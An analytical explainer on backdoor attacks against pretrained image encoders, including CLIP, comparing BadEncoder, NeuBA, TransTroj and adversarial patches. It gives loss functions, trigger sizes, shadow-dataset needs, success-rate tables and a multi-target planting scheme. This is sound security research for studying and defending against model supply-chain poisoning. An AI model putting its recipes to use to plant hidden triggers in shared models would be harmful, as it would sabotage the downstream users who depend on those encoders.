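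Removing the clean-picture term, which is there to hide the attack, lowered the clean accuracy and also destroyed the backdoor. In the example, the remaining terms come to −1.98 whether both birds move or only the marked one does, so the two outcomes are equally good. If both move, the classifier, which the user trains after the tampering, would learn that pictures at (0.98, 0.20) are birds and would label the marked bird correctly. Jia and colleagues attribute the result to the classifier's lower accuracy. It misclassified the reference input, so copying that picture's embedding no longer led to "truck".

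The attacker doesn't have to set the loss weights λ₁ and λ₂ precisely. Success rates were high once both were above certain thresholds. λ₁ could be as large as 10 without harm, but raising λ₂ above about 1 began to lower the success rate. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of pictures each term covers, which is 50,000 for the clean-picture term (weighted by λ₂) and one for the reference term (weighted by λ₁). Holding that many embeddings in place presumably leaves the encoder less freedom to react to the trigger, even though both terms are averages and the 50,000 pictures don't count for more in the sum.

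### Success rates and clean accuracy

The table gives the main 2021 results, in percent, for attacks with a single target class. The first six rows are for ResNet-18 encoders that Jia and colleagues trained themselves with SimCLR. The target classes were "priority sign" on GTSRB, "one" on SVHN, "truck" on STL10 and "airplane" on CIFAR10. The zero-shot tests instead used "stop sign" on GTSRB and "zero" on SVHN.

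| Encoder | Task | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Baseline success rate | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR10 | GTSRB | 81.84 | 82.27 | 2.79 | 98.64 |
| Trained on CIFAR10 | SVHN | 58.50 | 69.32 | 37.53 | 99.14 |
| Trained on CIFAR10 | STL10 | 76.14 | 76.18 | 10.38 | 99.73 |
| Trained on STL10 | GTSRB | 76.12 | 76.63 | 1.67 | 95.04 |
| Trained on STL10 | SVHN | 55.35 | 65.59 | 46.11 | 97.64 |
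| Trained on STL10 | CIFAR10 | 86.77 | 86.55 | 12.30 | 98.51 |
| Google, ImageNet | GTSRB | 76.53 | 78.42 | 5.47 | 98.93 |
| Google, ImageNet | SVHN | 72.55 | 73.77 | 32.28 | 99.93 |
| Google, ImageNet | STL10 | 95.66 | 95.68 | 10.24 | 99.99 |
| CLIP, trained classifier | GTSRB | 82.36 | 82.14 | 5.37 | 99.33 |
| CLIP, trained classifier | SVHN | 70.60 | 70.27 | 20.79 | 99.99 |
| CLIP, trained classifier | STL10 | 97.09 | 96.69 | 10.00 | 99.81 |
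| CLIP, zero-shot | GTSRB | 29.83 | 29.84 | 1.96 | 99.82 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | SVHN | 11.73 | 11.16 | 53.55 | 100.00 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | STL10 | 94.60 | 92.80 | 10.08 | 99.96 |

The success rate is at least 95% in every row. Jia and colleagues also found that the backdoored encoder gave marked test pictures embeddings much closer to the reference input's than the clean encoder did, so the attack seems to work through the similarity that the loss was designed to create.

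Clean accuracy fell by no more than 1.8 points in any row. The largest drop was for the zero-shot classifier on STL10, which fits the point that sentence vectors cannot adapt to shifted embeddings. The trained classifier on the same task lost only 0.4 points.

Oddly, tampering with the two small encoders raised accuracy on SVHN by more than 10 points. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training happens to produce better features for SVHN, whose pictures often contain distracting digits beside the main one. The choice of target does not seem to matter, since the CIFAR10 encoder gained about 10 points on SVHN even when the attack was aimed at traffic signs or trucks.

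This rise also shows that the clean-picture term protects only pictures like those in the shadow dataset, which here showed animals and vehicles. The embeddings of digits must have changed noticeably for accuracy to rise so much. A user would see only a slightly better encoder unless they had the clean one to compare it with. The comparison could reveal the change, but honest fine-tuning might cause a similar one.

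The user's choices about the classifier had little effect on the attack's success rate in these tests. With smaller classifiers, which had 128 and 64 neurons in their hidden layers, the rate was 99.90% on STL10. Training the classifier for 100 passes instead of 500 gave 99.96%. Raising the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) tenfold had the largest effect, but only lowered the success rate to 93.96%.

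### How large the trigger has to be

The default trigger for the small encoders was a conspicuous 10-by-10-pixel square on 32-by-32-pixel images. Jia and colleagues found that smaller squares often work too, but the minimum size depends on both the encoder and the task. With the CIFAR10 encoder, the success rate was high for squares of at least 3 by 3 pixels on SVHN, 5 by 5 on STL10 and 10 by 10 on GTSRB. With the STL10 encoder, a 3-by-3 square, which covers less than 1% of the image, was enough on GTSRB too.

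The size of the trigger did not visibly reduce clean accuracy, so an attacker can try several sizes and keep the smallest that works. The pattern is not critical either, since a random pattern in place of the white square gave a success rate of 100% on STL10.

Jia and colleagues added their trigger squares digitally, in the same corner of every picture, although they describe the triggers as physically realizable. A real sticker in front of a camera would vary in size, angle, lighting and position. For BadNets, Gu and colleagues photographed a real Post-it note on a stop sign.

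### Google's and OpenAI's encoders

Few people would download the small encoders, so Jia and colleagues repeated the attack on two encoders that companies had released: one that Google trained on ImageNet, and OpenAI's CLIP image encoder. Both take larger images, 224 by 224 pixels, and the trigger was a white square of 50 by 50 pixels.

For Google's encoder, the shadow dataset was a random 1% of ImageNet's training images, a little over 12,000. For CLIP, it was the CIFAR10 training set, with the images enlarged to fit. The attacker made 200 passes over the data in both cases but changed the weights in much smaller steps than with the small encoders, using a tenth of their learning rate for Google's encoder and a thousandth for CLIP. The smaller steps may be why CLIP's accuracy on SVHN barely changed, while the small encoders' accuracy rose so much.

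The zero-shot results show that the attack can work even when the user's classifier is poor. CLIP's zero-shot classifier gets fewer than a third of ordinary traffic signs right, but with the backdoored encoder it labelled 99.82% of marked ones "stop sign". The marked pictures all have embeddings close to that of the reference input, so the classifier only has to get that input right. The attacker did not need to alter the text encoder or know the exact sentences the user would write, as long as the sentence for "stop sign" was still the closest to the reference input.

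### Comparison with the latent backdoor

Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor attack needs labelled pictures to preserve the model's normal behaviour. BadEncoder instead uses the clean encoder's embeddings, which anyone with the weights can calculate for any picture, labelled or not.

In the direct comparison on a SimCLR encoder, the amount of labelled data clearly limited the latent backdoor. When Jia and colleagues gave the attack 50% instead of 10% of the task's non-target test pictures, its success rate rose from 7.14% to 12.63% on GTSRB and from 0.19% to 24.16% on SVHN. BadEncoder's results changed by at most 0.2 points, as expected, since it uses none of those pictures.

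Jia and colleagues also suggest that BadEncoder succeeds much more often because it optimizes the encoder directly, while the latent backdoor goes through a classifier built on top of the encoder. Their experiment cannot separate this explanation from the shortage of target-class pictures, since both methods had only one. But BadEncoder is clearly the better choice for an attacker with a single picture and no labels.

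### Later reproductions

Other researchers have since used BadEncoder to test their defences. They have no stake in making the attack look strong, except that a defence looks more impressive against an attack that works.

In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) stayed close to the original conditions. They used a ResNet-18 encoder trained on CIFAR10, an SVHN classifier, "one" as the target class and a white square of 10 by 10 pixels. With no defence in place, the attack succeeded 99.48% of the time, compared with 99.14% in 2021. Clean accuracy was 79.11%, about ten points higher than in the original, so some detail of the training must have differed even though they followed the published settings.

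Chen and colleagues ran a harder test of BadEncoder when they reproduced it for their detector, DEFUSE. They also used a ResNet-18, but trained it with SimSiam, a relative of SimCLR, on ImageNet-100, a set of detailed photographs in 100 classes. The images were 224 by 224 pixels and the trigger was a 50-by-50 patch. The attack succeeded 84.1% of the time, and clean accuracy was 62.0%. With 100 classes of equal size, the success rate without a backdoor should be about 1%, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the 84.1%.

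Still, the attack failed on about one marked picture in six, compared with fewer than one in twenty in each of the main results from 2021. Resolution alone is unlikely to be the reason, because Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded about 99% of the time or more on Google's encoder and CLIP with pictures of the same size. The larger number of classes, the different training method or the linear final classifier may have mattered, but the results don't show which did.

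The attack may also have lowered accuracy. Chen and colleagues list no figure for an untampered ResNet-18, but two that they attacked by poisoning the training data scored 65.1% and 65.7%. If a clean encoder would score about the same, BadEncoder lowered accuracy by three or four points. A user might notice a drop of that size by comparing the encoder's accuracy with a published benchmark.

### Larger tasks and fine-tuned encoders

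The 2021 experiments used images and tasks that are easy by current standards, with at most 43 classes per task. The traffic signs and house numbers were only 32 pixels wide and had to be enlarged sevenfold for Google's encoder and CLIP, which adds no detail. An encoder may pick out a crisp white square more easily in a blurry picture than in a sharp, cluttered photograph, and the lower success rate on ImageNet-100 is consistent with this. All the tasks were classification, and an attack that reliably changes a label might have less effect on a system that searches or describes images.

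Jia and colleagues kept the encoder's weights frozen in every test, so the user's classifier received exactly the embeddings that the attacker had prepared. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and BadEncoder's loss has no term for making the backdoor survive such changes.

The latent backdoor shows that a backdoor may not survive fine-tuning. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that its success rate falls from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tunes every layer. In the paper's own test on tissue images with two classes, "tumor" and "no tumor", the success rate after full fine-tuning was 1.89%, counting only pictures from the other class that the trigger switched to the target. The rate was 57.02% when the count included pictures that already belonged to the target class.

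BadEncoder was not among the four earlier attacks in that comparison. It also differs from the latent backdoor because it trains the whole encoder to react to the trigger instead of tying the trigger to one chosen layer. This might make the backdoor harder to erase, but testing that would require experiments that fine-tune a BadEncoder model directly.

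## What the attacker needs to know about the downstream task

BadEncoder's attacker chooses a task and a target class before altering the encoder, and needs at least one picture of that class. Some attacks require more, such as Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor, which needs labelled pictures from the user's task or a similar one. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) presents NeuBA as needing no knowledge of the task. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes TransTroj the same way, although that attack uses pictures of the target class.

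An attacker who knows less about the downstream task has less control over the result. An attacker with pictures of stop signs can aim for the label "stop sign". One who knows nothing about the task can only expect most marked pictures to get the same label, and will not know which label until the user's system is running.

| What the attacker has | Attack | What the attacker can expect |
|---|---|---|
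| Labelled pictures from the task or a similar one | Latent backdoor | A chosen class in that task |
| A few pictures of the target class | BadEncoder, TransTroj | A chosen class in any task that includes it, if the user's classifier recognises the pictures |
| The name of the target class, and CLIP's text encoder | Untested in the work described here | Probably a chosen class, at least with a zero-shot classifier |
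| The general kind of task | BadEncoder or TransTroj, aimed at a likely class | A chosen class, if the guess is right |
| Nothing about the task | NeuBA | One label for most marked pictures, but not a chosen one |

The table ranks attacks by how much the attacker must know about the downstream task, not by how well they work. The latent backdoor requires the most knowledge but did far worse than BadEncoder on a SimCLR encoder.

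### Choosing the reference picture

BadEncoder gives marked pictures the embedding of a reference input, so it works only if the user's classifier recognises that reference input. Jia and colleagues tested this with three pictures of trucks from the internet. They used their CIFAR10-trained encoder, with STL10 as the downstream task. Without a backdoor, the success rate was 10.38%.

| Reference input | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
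|---|---|---|
| First truck | 76.18 | 99.73 |
| Second truck | 76.10 | 11.64 |
| Third truck | 75.63 | 0.23 |
| All three | 75.33 | 99.24 |

The classifier labelled the first picture a truck but misread the other two. The marked pictures copied their embeddings and so inherited the mistake.

A success rate of 0.23% is much lower than the baseline. STL10 has 8,000 test pictures, so the classifier labelled only about 18 of the marked ones "truck", even though roughly 800 of them show trucks. The trigger was clearly still changing the classifier's answers, but to a class other than "truck". The trigger may also have been sending most pictures to another class in the second truck's case, although its 11.64% success rate is also consistent with a backdoor that does nothing.

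Jia and colleagues avoid this problem in their main BadEncoder results by assuming that the classifier built on the backdoored encoder labels the default reference input correctly. Their success rates of 95% and above therefore apply to an attacker who has already found such an input. A real attacker cannot run the user's classifier to check. They could train a similar classifier, but that would require labelled pictures, which BadEncoder is supposed not to need.

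Using several reference inputs is an easier precaution. The trigger term then averages the marked picture's similarity to each of them, so training pulls marked pictures towards a direction in between. Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, and the classifier outputs "truck" for directions below 45 degrees and "bird" for directions above it. If three reference trucks lie at 10, 50 and 60 degrees, the classifier labels two of them as birds. The direction with the highest average similarity to all three is about 40 degrees, so the classifier still labels marked pictures there as trucks.

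Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack works as long as the classifier gets at least one reference input right. That conclusion seems too strong for a test with three pictures. If the trucks in the example were at 10, 60 and 70 degrees, the best direction would be about 47 degrees and the attack would fail, even though the classifier gets one reference input right. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and the features that make one truck look like a ship and another like a car may partly cancel out. An attacker with ten pictures probably has a better chance than one with three, but the result still depends on the pictures.

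### What the shadow dataset has to contain

Jia and colleagues compared three shadow datasets of 10,000 images each: some of the CIFAR10 images they had trained the encoder on, CIFAR10 test images it had not been trained on, and food photographs from Food101. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Task | Pictures from the encoder's training | Unseen CIFAR10 pictures | Food photographs | Baseline |
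|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 99.55 | 99.43 | 98.15 | 10.38 |
| GTSRB | 98.19 | 97.52 | 93.27 | 2.79 |
| SVHN | 98.30 | 98.06 | 84.80 | 37.53 |

Having the original training pictures made almost no difference. Switching to food photographs lowered the attack's success rate by 1.4 points on STL10, about 5 on traffic signs and 13.5 on house numbers (SVHN). The drop on SVHN is larger than it looks because the success rate was already high without the backdoor, which added about 61 points with the training pictures and 47 with the food photographs. Clean accuracy with the food photographs was never more than 0.2 points below that of the untampered encoder, so a poor choice of shadow data weakens the attack without making it easier to notice.

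It is unclear why food images work worse than CIFAR10 images on house numbers, since CIFAR10's animals and vehicles don't look like digits either. One possible reason is that the encoder learned its features from CIFAR10, so CIFAR10 images probably activate more of them than food images do.

Jia and colleagues also varied the number of pictures in the shadow dataset. Success rates were high once it was larger than about 20% of the pretraining dataset, or 10,000 pictures for CIFAR10. Increasing the number from 10,000 to 50,000 raised the rates on all three tasks by less than one percentage point.

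The percentage is misleading for larger encoders, because the attacks on Google's encoder and CLIP succeeded with much smaller fractions. Wang and colleagues tested TransTroj with shadow datasets of 512 to 50,000 ImageNet pictures, and success rates were high above 10,000 pictures, about 1% of the original collection. The absolute number of pictures seems to matter much more than the fraction. With a very small set, the encoder can probably fit those particular marked pictures without learning to react to the trigger in others. An attacker can easily download 10,000 unlabelled photographs, so the shadow dataset is not much of an obstacle.

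### Working from a class name or a kind of task

An attacker who knows only the name of the target class can usually search the internet for a picture of it and then use BadEncoder as before.

With CLIP, the attacker could in principle use text instead of a reference picture, by running "A photo of a stop sign" through the text encoder and training the image encoder to map marked pictures to the resulting vector. A zero-shot classifier compares pictures with vectors of this kind, so the attacker would not have to worry about the classifier misclassifying a reference picture. A classifier trained on picture embeddings might respond differently, because its training data included no sentence embeddings. Jia and colleagues used a reference picture even in their zero-shot tests, so their results do not show how well a class name alone would work.

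Sometimes the attacker knows the kind of task but not its list of classes. Jin and colleagues' Poison-then-Hide, for example, assumes the attacker has this knowledge of the task. Knowing the kind of task can be enough to guess a target class. A system that reads traffic signs will almost certainly have a class for stop signs, although a system for Swedish roads may not have one for US speed limits. If the attacker guesses correctly, the attack is the same as one with a known target class.

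### Choosing the embedding in advance

Attackers have also tried to do without a target class. An early example, *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019), attacked general-purpose image networks pretrained on ImageNet and included a test on a flower dataset. NeuBA came two years later and works on both language models and image models. The image version has four steps:

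1. The attacker designs six triggers, each a 4-by-4-pixel chessboard pattern for the lower right corner of the picture. The attacker also assigns each trigger a fixed vector, choosing vectors that are far apart.
2. During pretraining, the attacker adds a second loss to the ordinary one. It penalizes the encoder when a marked picture's embedding differs from the vector assigned to its trigger.
3. The user downloads the encoder, adds a linear classifier and trains both on the task.
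4. The attacker tries each trigger on the finished system to find out which label it produces.

The vectors correspond to no class and lie in parts of the embedding space where the user has few or no training pictures, so the label there depends mostly on chance in the classifier's training. Zhang and colleagues found that the same trigger could produce different labels when they repeated the fine-tuning with a different random seed, the number that sets the classifier's initial weights.

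The NeuBA experiments tested two image networks, VGG-16 and a vision transformer, on three classification tasks: recyclable or organic waste, cats or dogs, and two kinds of traffic sign. The attack's success rate was 100% for every label, with no loss of clean accuracy. However, each success rate is the best result for that label over several fine-tuning runs. A real attacker faces a single fine-tuned model and must accept whatever labels the triggers produce in it.

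Two-class tasks also make it easy to reach a particular label. Suppose each of the six triggers lands on a random class, independently of the others. The chance that at least one lands on the class the attacker wants is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)^6$$

where c is the number of classes. This is 98% for two classes, 47% for ten and 13% for the 43 classes of the full traffic-sign task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that NeuBA is hard to apply when a task has more classes than the attacker has triggers.

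Batch normalization also limits NeuBA. In a version of VGG with batch normalization, every trigger led to "organic" on the waste task and to "give way" on the traffic sign task. On the cats and dogs task, the success rates were 53.7% and 80.0%. Zhang and colleagues saw the same tendency in ResNet, the architecture of the small encoders in the BadEncoder experiments. An attacker can still cause errors when all the triggers lead to one class, but using six triggers then has no advantage over using one.

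### Optimizing the trigger and then the encoder

TransTroj starts with a target class, such as "sunflower", and ten pictures of it from the internet. BadEncoder's trigger is a white square that the clean encoder doesn't associate with the target, so tampering has to create the whole association. In TransTroj, Wang and colleagues first look for a trigger that already makes the clean encoder represent an image much as it would a sunflower. They expected this kind of backdoor to survive fine-tuning because the user's own sunflower pictures would help to maintain it.

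The attacker runs the ten pictures through the clean encoder f and averages their embeddings to get a target vector v. In the first stage, the encoder's weights stay fixed and the attacker optimizes the trigger e, a faint pattern covering the whole picture:

$$\max_{e} \; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f(x \oplus e),\, v\big)$$

Here D is the shadow dataset and s is cosine similarity. The pattern may change each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues call the resulting similarity "pre-indistinguishability" because it exists before anyone alters the encoder.

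In the second stage, the trigger stays fixed and the attacker trains a copy of the encoder, f′:

$$\min_{f'} \; -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, v\big) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

The first term moves the embeddings of marked pictures even closer to v, which gives "post-indistinguishability". The second keeps the embeddings of ordinary pictures in place, and Wang and colleagues set its weight λ to 10. (Their paper omits the minus signs from this loss, presumably by mistake, since minimizing it would then push the embeddings apart.) Because v is a fixed vector, TransTroj doesn't need the separate term that BadEncoder uses to stop the reference input's embedding from drifting.

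Wang and colleagues compared the three attacks after fine-tuning every layer of the encoder for 20 passes. The table gives success rates in percent for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Caltech 101 and Caltech 256 contain photographs of objects, and Oxford-IIIT Pet contains photographs of cat and dog breeds.

| Task | BadEncoder | NeuBA | TransTroj |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.81 | 13.74 | 100.0 |
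| CIFAR-100 | 1.12 | 4.62 | 100.0 |
| GTSRB | 5.75 | 7.71 | 100.0 |
| Caltech 101 | 1.04 | 9.85 | 98.68 |
| Caltech 256 | 26.87 | 2.92 | 98.79 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 81.28 | 4.47 | 99.73 |

BadEncoder's attack success rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are about what an untampered encoder would give with ten and a hundred classes, so fine-tuning seems to have removed the backdoor there. The backdoor mostly survived on the pets dataset. NeuBA's poor results fit the problem with batch normalization, which ResNet-18 uses. NeuBA did better on two other networks, reaching 49% to 64% on VGG-11 and 56% to 82% on a vision transformer.

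The comparison may be unfair to BadEncoder. Its success rate on the vision transformer was below 0.5% on all six tasks, and 0.09% on CIFAR-10, where a trigger with no effect should have scored about 10% if the test pictures included the target class, as the definition of the success rate implies. The trigger may have worked but led to the wrong class, as happened with Jia and colleagues' third truck. Wang and colleagues also had to extend NeuBA themselves to tasks with more than two classes. But TransTroj's lead is too large for these details to explain all of it.

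Clean accuracy with TransTroj was usually within a point of the untampered encoder's, but on the pets dataset it fell by about 3.5 points with both VGG-11 and the vision transformer. The attack also needs a strong enough trigger. When Wang and colleagues lowered the limit on pixel changes from 10 to 3 on Caltech 256, the success rate dropped significantly because the fainter pattern could no longer imitate the target class on the clean encoder.

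### What "no knowledge of the downstream task" means

Wang and colleagues list both BadEncoder and TransTroj as attacks that need no prior knowledge. They mean that the attacker has no access to the user's dataset and cannot interfere with the fine-tuning. But the attacker still chooses "sunflower" as the target class, finds ten pictures of sunflowers, and succeeds only if the user's task has a sunflower class. In *DSBA*, Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026) similarly describe their attacker as "lacking knowledge of downstream tasks", although the attacker computes a target embedding from several reference inputs for each target class.

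These claims are reasonable about access to data, but they can mislead someone judging the risk to a particular system. For example, an encoder with a sunflower backdoor is a serious problem for an app that identifies flowers, but the attacker cannot use it to make a traffic-sign reader output "sunflower" because the reader has no such label.

The trigger would probably still cause errors in the traffic-sign reader, because marked pictures would have similar embeddings and the classifier would tend to give them all the same label. An experiment on clean encoders supports this. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) altered pictures so that their embeddings resembled that of an elephant picture, then ran them through a CIFAR10 classifier, which has no elephant class. About 88% of the altered pictures got the label the classifier gave the elephant picture. An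 attacker whose target class is missing therefore has to try the trigger to learn what it does, much like one using NeuBA.

### Attacking an encoder without altering it

An attacker can also use adversarial examples against a clean encoder. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this called AdvEncoder, in which the attacker downloads a public encoder without knowing its training data or the user's task.

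AdvEncoder trains a small network to produce a single pattern that works on many pictures. The pattern can be faint noise over the whole picture or a visible patch covering 3% of it. The training loss rewards patterns that move a picture's embedding away from its original position and change the picture's fine texture, and it penalizes large changes to the pixels. The attack has no target class and counts as successful if the user's classifier changes its prediction.

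Zhou and colleagues tested encoders from fourteen training methods on four tasks. The average success rate for each encoder ranged from 78% to 95% with the patch and from 61% to 88% with the faint noise. Many of the patch results on the ten-class tasks were close to 90%. A patch that sent every picture to the same class would produce this result, since about a tenth of the pictures would have had that label anyway. If that is what happened, the patch achieves roughly what NeuBA does, but on an encoder that nobody has tampered with.

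Tampering should therefore be most useful to an attacker who wants a particular class. Lei and colleagues tried to force a particular class without tampering with the encoder. Their attacker picks a "threat image" and trains a network to generate noise that gives other pictures the same embedding. When the network generated different noise for each picture, the success rate averaged more than 99.9% on each of three tasks. With one noise pattern for all pictures, the average was 76.08% on STL10, 34.94% on CIFAR10 and 9.13% on ANIMALS10, a set of animal photographs. These figures somewhat overstate how often the attacker gets the intended class, because an altered picture counts as a success if it gets the same label as the threat image, even if that label is wrong.

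Adding separate noise to each picture is much less convenient for the attacker than using a trigger, because the attacker has to process every picture digitally before it reaches the user's system. A backdoor trigger is the same every time, so the attacker can put it on a sticker or give it to someone else to use.

The success rate of fixed noise varied widely between encoders, which the averages don't show. On STL10, it was 0.18% for an encoder trained with BYOL and 93.79% for one trained with SimCLR. BadEncoder reached 99.73% on the same task, also with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10 with SimCLR. Tampering may therefore have added only a few percentage points in this case, though the experiments used different targets and counted success differently. On ANIMALS10, fixed noise succeeded only 22.92% of the time with the same clean SimCLR encoder, so an attacker who relies on a clean encoder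 cannot count on one pattern working across tasks.

These results also help explain TransTroj, whose first stage essentially searches for fixed noise that works on a clean encoder. The second stage alters the encoder to make the noise more reliable.

An untampered encoder protects its user from BadEncoder's white square but not from AdvEncoder's patch. Publishing an encoder's weights lets anyone search for such patterns, and Zhou and colleagues found that their noise often also worked on encoders trained on other data or with other methods.

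## Attacking several downstream tasks through one encoder

Many systems may depend on the same encoder, and a dishonest supplier may want to interfere with several of them. BadEncoder can plant several backdoors in one encoder at once. Jia and colleagues wrote its loss as a sum over targets, and an attack on one class of one task is the simplest case. They present the ability to attack several tasks as an advantage over the latent backdoor, which is designed to attack only one.

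Here, a target is a downstream task paired with one of its classes. "Priority sign" and "stop sign" in the same traffic-sign task are two separate targets. For each target, the attacker chooses a different trigger and collects at least one reference input.

### The loss for several targets

Suppose there are t pairs. Pair i has its own trigger eᵢ and nᵢ reference inputs, written rᵢⱼ. As before, f is the clean encoder, f′ the altered copy, D the shadow dataset and s cosine similarity. The trigger term becomes

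$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D| \sum_{i} n_i}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x \oplus e_i),\, f'(r_{ij})\big)$$

and the reference term becomes

$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{\sum_{i} n_i}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} s\big(f'(r_{ij}),\, f(r_{ij})\big)$$

L₀ and L₁ work as before, except that each trigger now has its own reference inputs. The clean-picture term L₂ stays the same because it involves no triggers. The attacker still minimizes L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂.

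L₀ is an average over reference inputs, so each new target reduces the weight of the others. With three pairs and one reference input each, every trigger accounts for a third of the term. A pair with ten reference inputs gets ten times the weight of a pair with one, so an attacker who adds reference inputs for a difficult target reduces the weight of the other targets.

The loss has no term that separates the effects of different triggers. Images with different triggers get different embeddings only because the clean encoder already gave the reference inputs different embeddings, and L₁ preserves them. If the clean encoder barely distinguishes two target classes, such as two similar dog breeds, the effects of their triggers will probably be hard to keep separate.

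Attacking more targets also takes more computation. Every shadow image needs one marked copy per trigger, so f′ processes four versions of each image with three targets, compared with two versions for a single target.

### An example with three tasks

Suppose an attacker wants a purple square to trigger the output "truck" from a photograph classifier, a white square to trigger "priority sign" from a traffic-sign classifier, and a green square to trigger "one" from a house-number classifier. For simplicity, this example treats each embedding as a direction on a circle. The clean encoder maps the reference images of the truck, the priority sign and the digit to 20, 140 and 260 degrees, respectively.

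After training, pictures with the purple or white square lie 10 degrees from their reference inputs, and those with the green square lie 25 degrees away. The similarities are about 0.98, 0.98 and 0.91, so L₀ is about −0.96. If the other loss terms are unchanged, the total loss is about −2.96.

Three users download this encoder, and each trains a classifier for one of the tasks. All three classifiers receive embeddings from the same circle, but each divides it among its own classes. The table shows the label each classifier gives to pictures with each trigger, with the range of directions for that label in brackets.

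| Trigger | Marked pictures gather near | Photograph classifier | Traffic-sign classifier | House-number classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple square | 20° | truck (330° to 80°) | yield (300° to 100°) | seven (310° to 60°) |
| White square | 140° | bird (80° to 200°) | priority sign (100° to 180°) | eight (60° to 220°) |
| Green square | 260° | ship (200° to 330°) | stop (180° to 300°) | one (220° to 310°) |

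The attacker gets the intended label when each trigger appears in its own task.

The average in L₀ can hide a weak trigger. If pictures with the green square were 60 degrees from the reference digit, L₀ would still be about −0.82, but those pictures would lie at 200 or 320 degrees, where the house-number classifier would label them "eight" or "seven".

### Triggers in tasks they were not made for

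The attacker did not choose the other six labels in the table. A photograph with the white square gets an embedding like that of a priority sign. The photograph classifier has no class for priority signs, but 140 degrees falls in its range for "bird", so it labels marked ships, trucks and dogs as birds. The attacker could predict this label by running a picture of a priority sign through the same classifier.

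This is reasoning, not an experimental result. Jia and colleagues tested tasks that the attack was not aimed at, but only with unmarked pictures. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.67 points in twelve such tests, so users with those tasks would have little reason to suspect the encoder.

Still, there is good reason to expect the effect. The trigger term pulls every marked shadow picture towards the reference input, whatever the picture shows. When the shadow dataset was CIFAR10, the attacker trained the traffic-sign trigger on marked animals and vehicles, and it then worked on traffic signs. It should work at least as well at pulling STL10's animals and vehicles towards the embedding of a sign. Lei and colleagues' test with the elephant picture also supports this expectation.

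The downstream classifier may still split images containing the trigger between two labels if their embeddings cluster near a decision boundary. If the task lacks the target class but includes a similar one, the classifier will most likely choose the similar class. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that a trigger aimed at "Rottweiler" also caused many images to be classified as other dogs, including "Doberman". That attack poisoned the encoder's training data, but the same should apply when an attacker alters the weights, since similar classes have similar embeddings in either case.

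Tasks that share a target class can share a trigger, so an attacker may need far fewer triggers than there are tasks. In their TransTroj experiments, Wang and colleagues chose three classes that appear in CIFAR-100, Caltech 101 and Caltech 256. The classes were sunflower, leopard and kangaroo. For each class, they trained one backdoored encoder with one trigger and fine-tuned it separately for all three tasks. Attack success rates ranged from 97.24% to 100%, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.76 points.

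### Three targets in one encoder

Jia and colleagues tested several targets at once on their encoder trained on CIFAR10. In one experiment they attacked three classes of STL10, and in the other they attacked one class in each of three tasks. The triggers in both were 10-by-10-pixel squares, with a white one in the lower right corner, a green one in the upper left and a purple one in the centre. The figures are percentages.

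| Experiment | Target | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes | STL10, "airplane" | 76.14 | 75.61 | 99.73 |
| Three classes | STL10, "horse" | 76.14 | 75.61 | 99.86 |
| Three classes | STL10, "truck" | 76.14 | 75.61 | 100.00 |
| Three tasks | GTSRB, "priority sign" | 81.84 | 82.98 | 93.35 |
| Three tasks | SVHN, "one" | 58.50 | 69.74 | 100.00 |
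| Three tasks | STL10, "truck" | 76.14 | 75.75 | 100.00 |

The experiment with three classes shows more clearly that the triggers stay separate. All three triggers work on the same classifier, so a trigger that moved pictures to the wrong reference input would produce the wrong label and lower the success rate. The attacker can choose between "airplane", "horse" and "truck" by changing the square.

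The only weak result is for traffic signs. The attack succeeded 98.64% of the time when the encoder had only that target, and failures were about five times as common when it had two more. The other two targets may have interfered, but this was a single run, so the difference could also be due to chance. The traffic-sign task also needed the largest square on this encoder, so it had the least margin.

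Jia and colleagues give no baseline success rates for the green and purple squares. A purple square in the middle of a picture covers more of the subject than a white one in the corner, and might change a clean classifier's predictions differently. Still, no plausible baseline would explain success rates near 100% for three different classes of STL10.

### More targets, and triggers that get confused

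Wang and colleagues tested TransTroj with up to five targets in one ResNet-18. They optimized a separate trigger for each of five tasks, trained a single backdoored encoder, and fine-tuned all its layers separately for each task. Three of the targets also appear in their single-target tests, so the results can be compared directly. The figures are again percentages.

| Task and target class | Success rate as the only target | Success rate as one of five |
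|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, "leopard" | 100.0 | 99.89 |
| Caltech 101, "sunflower" | 98.68 | 98.21 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet, "Samoyed" | 99.73 | 99.51 |

The other two were "yield sign" on GTSRB, at 99.98%, and "dog" on Caltech 256, at 99.27%. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point on every task. The backdoors interfere with each other a little at most, although this experiment could miss some interference. For example, if the "dog" trigger moved images to the part of the feature space meant for Samoyeds, the Caltech classifier would probably still label them "dog".

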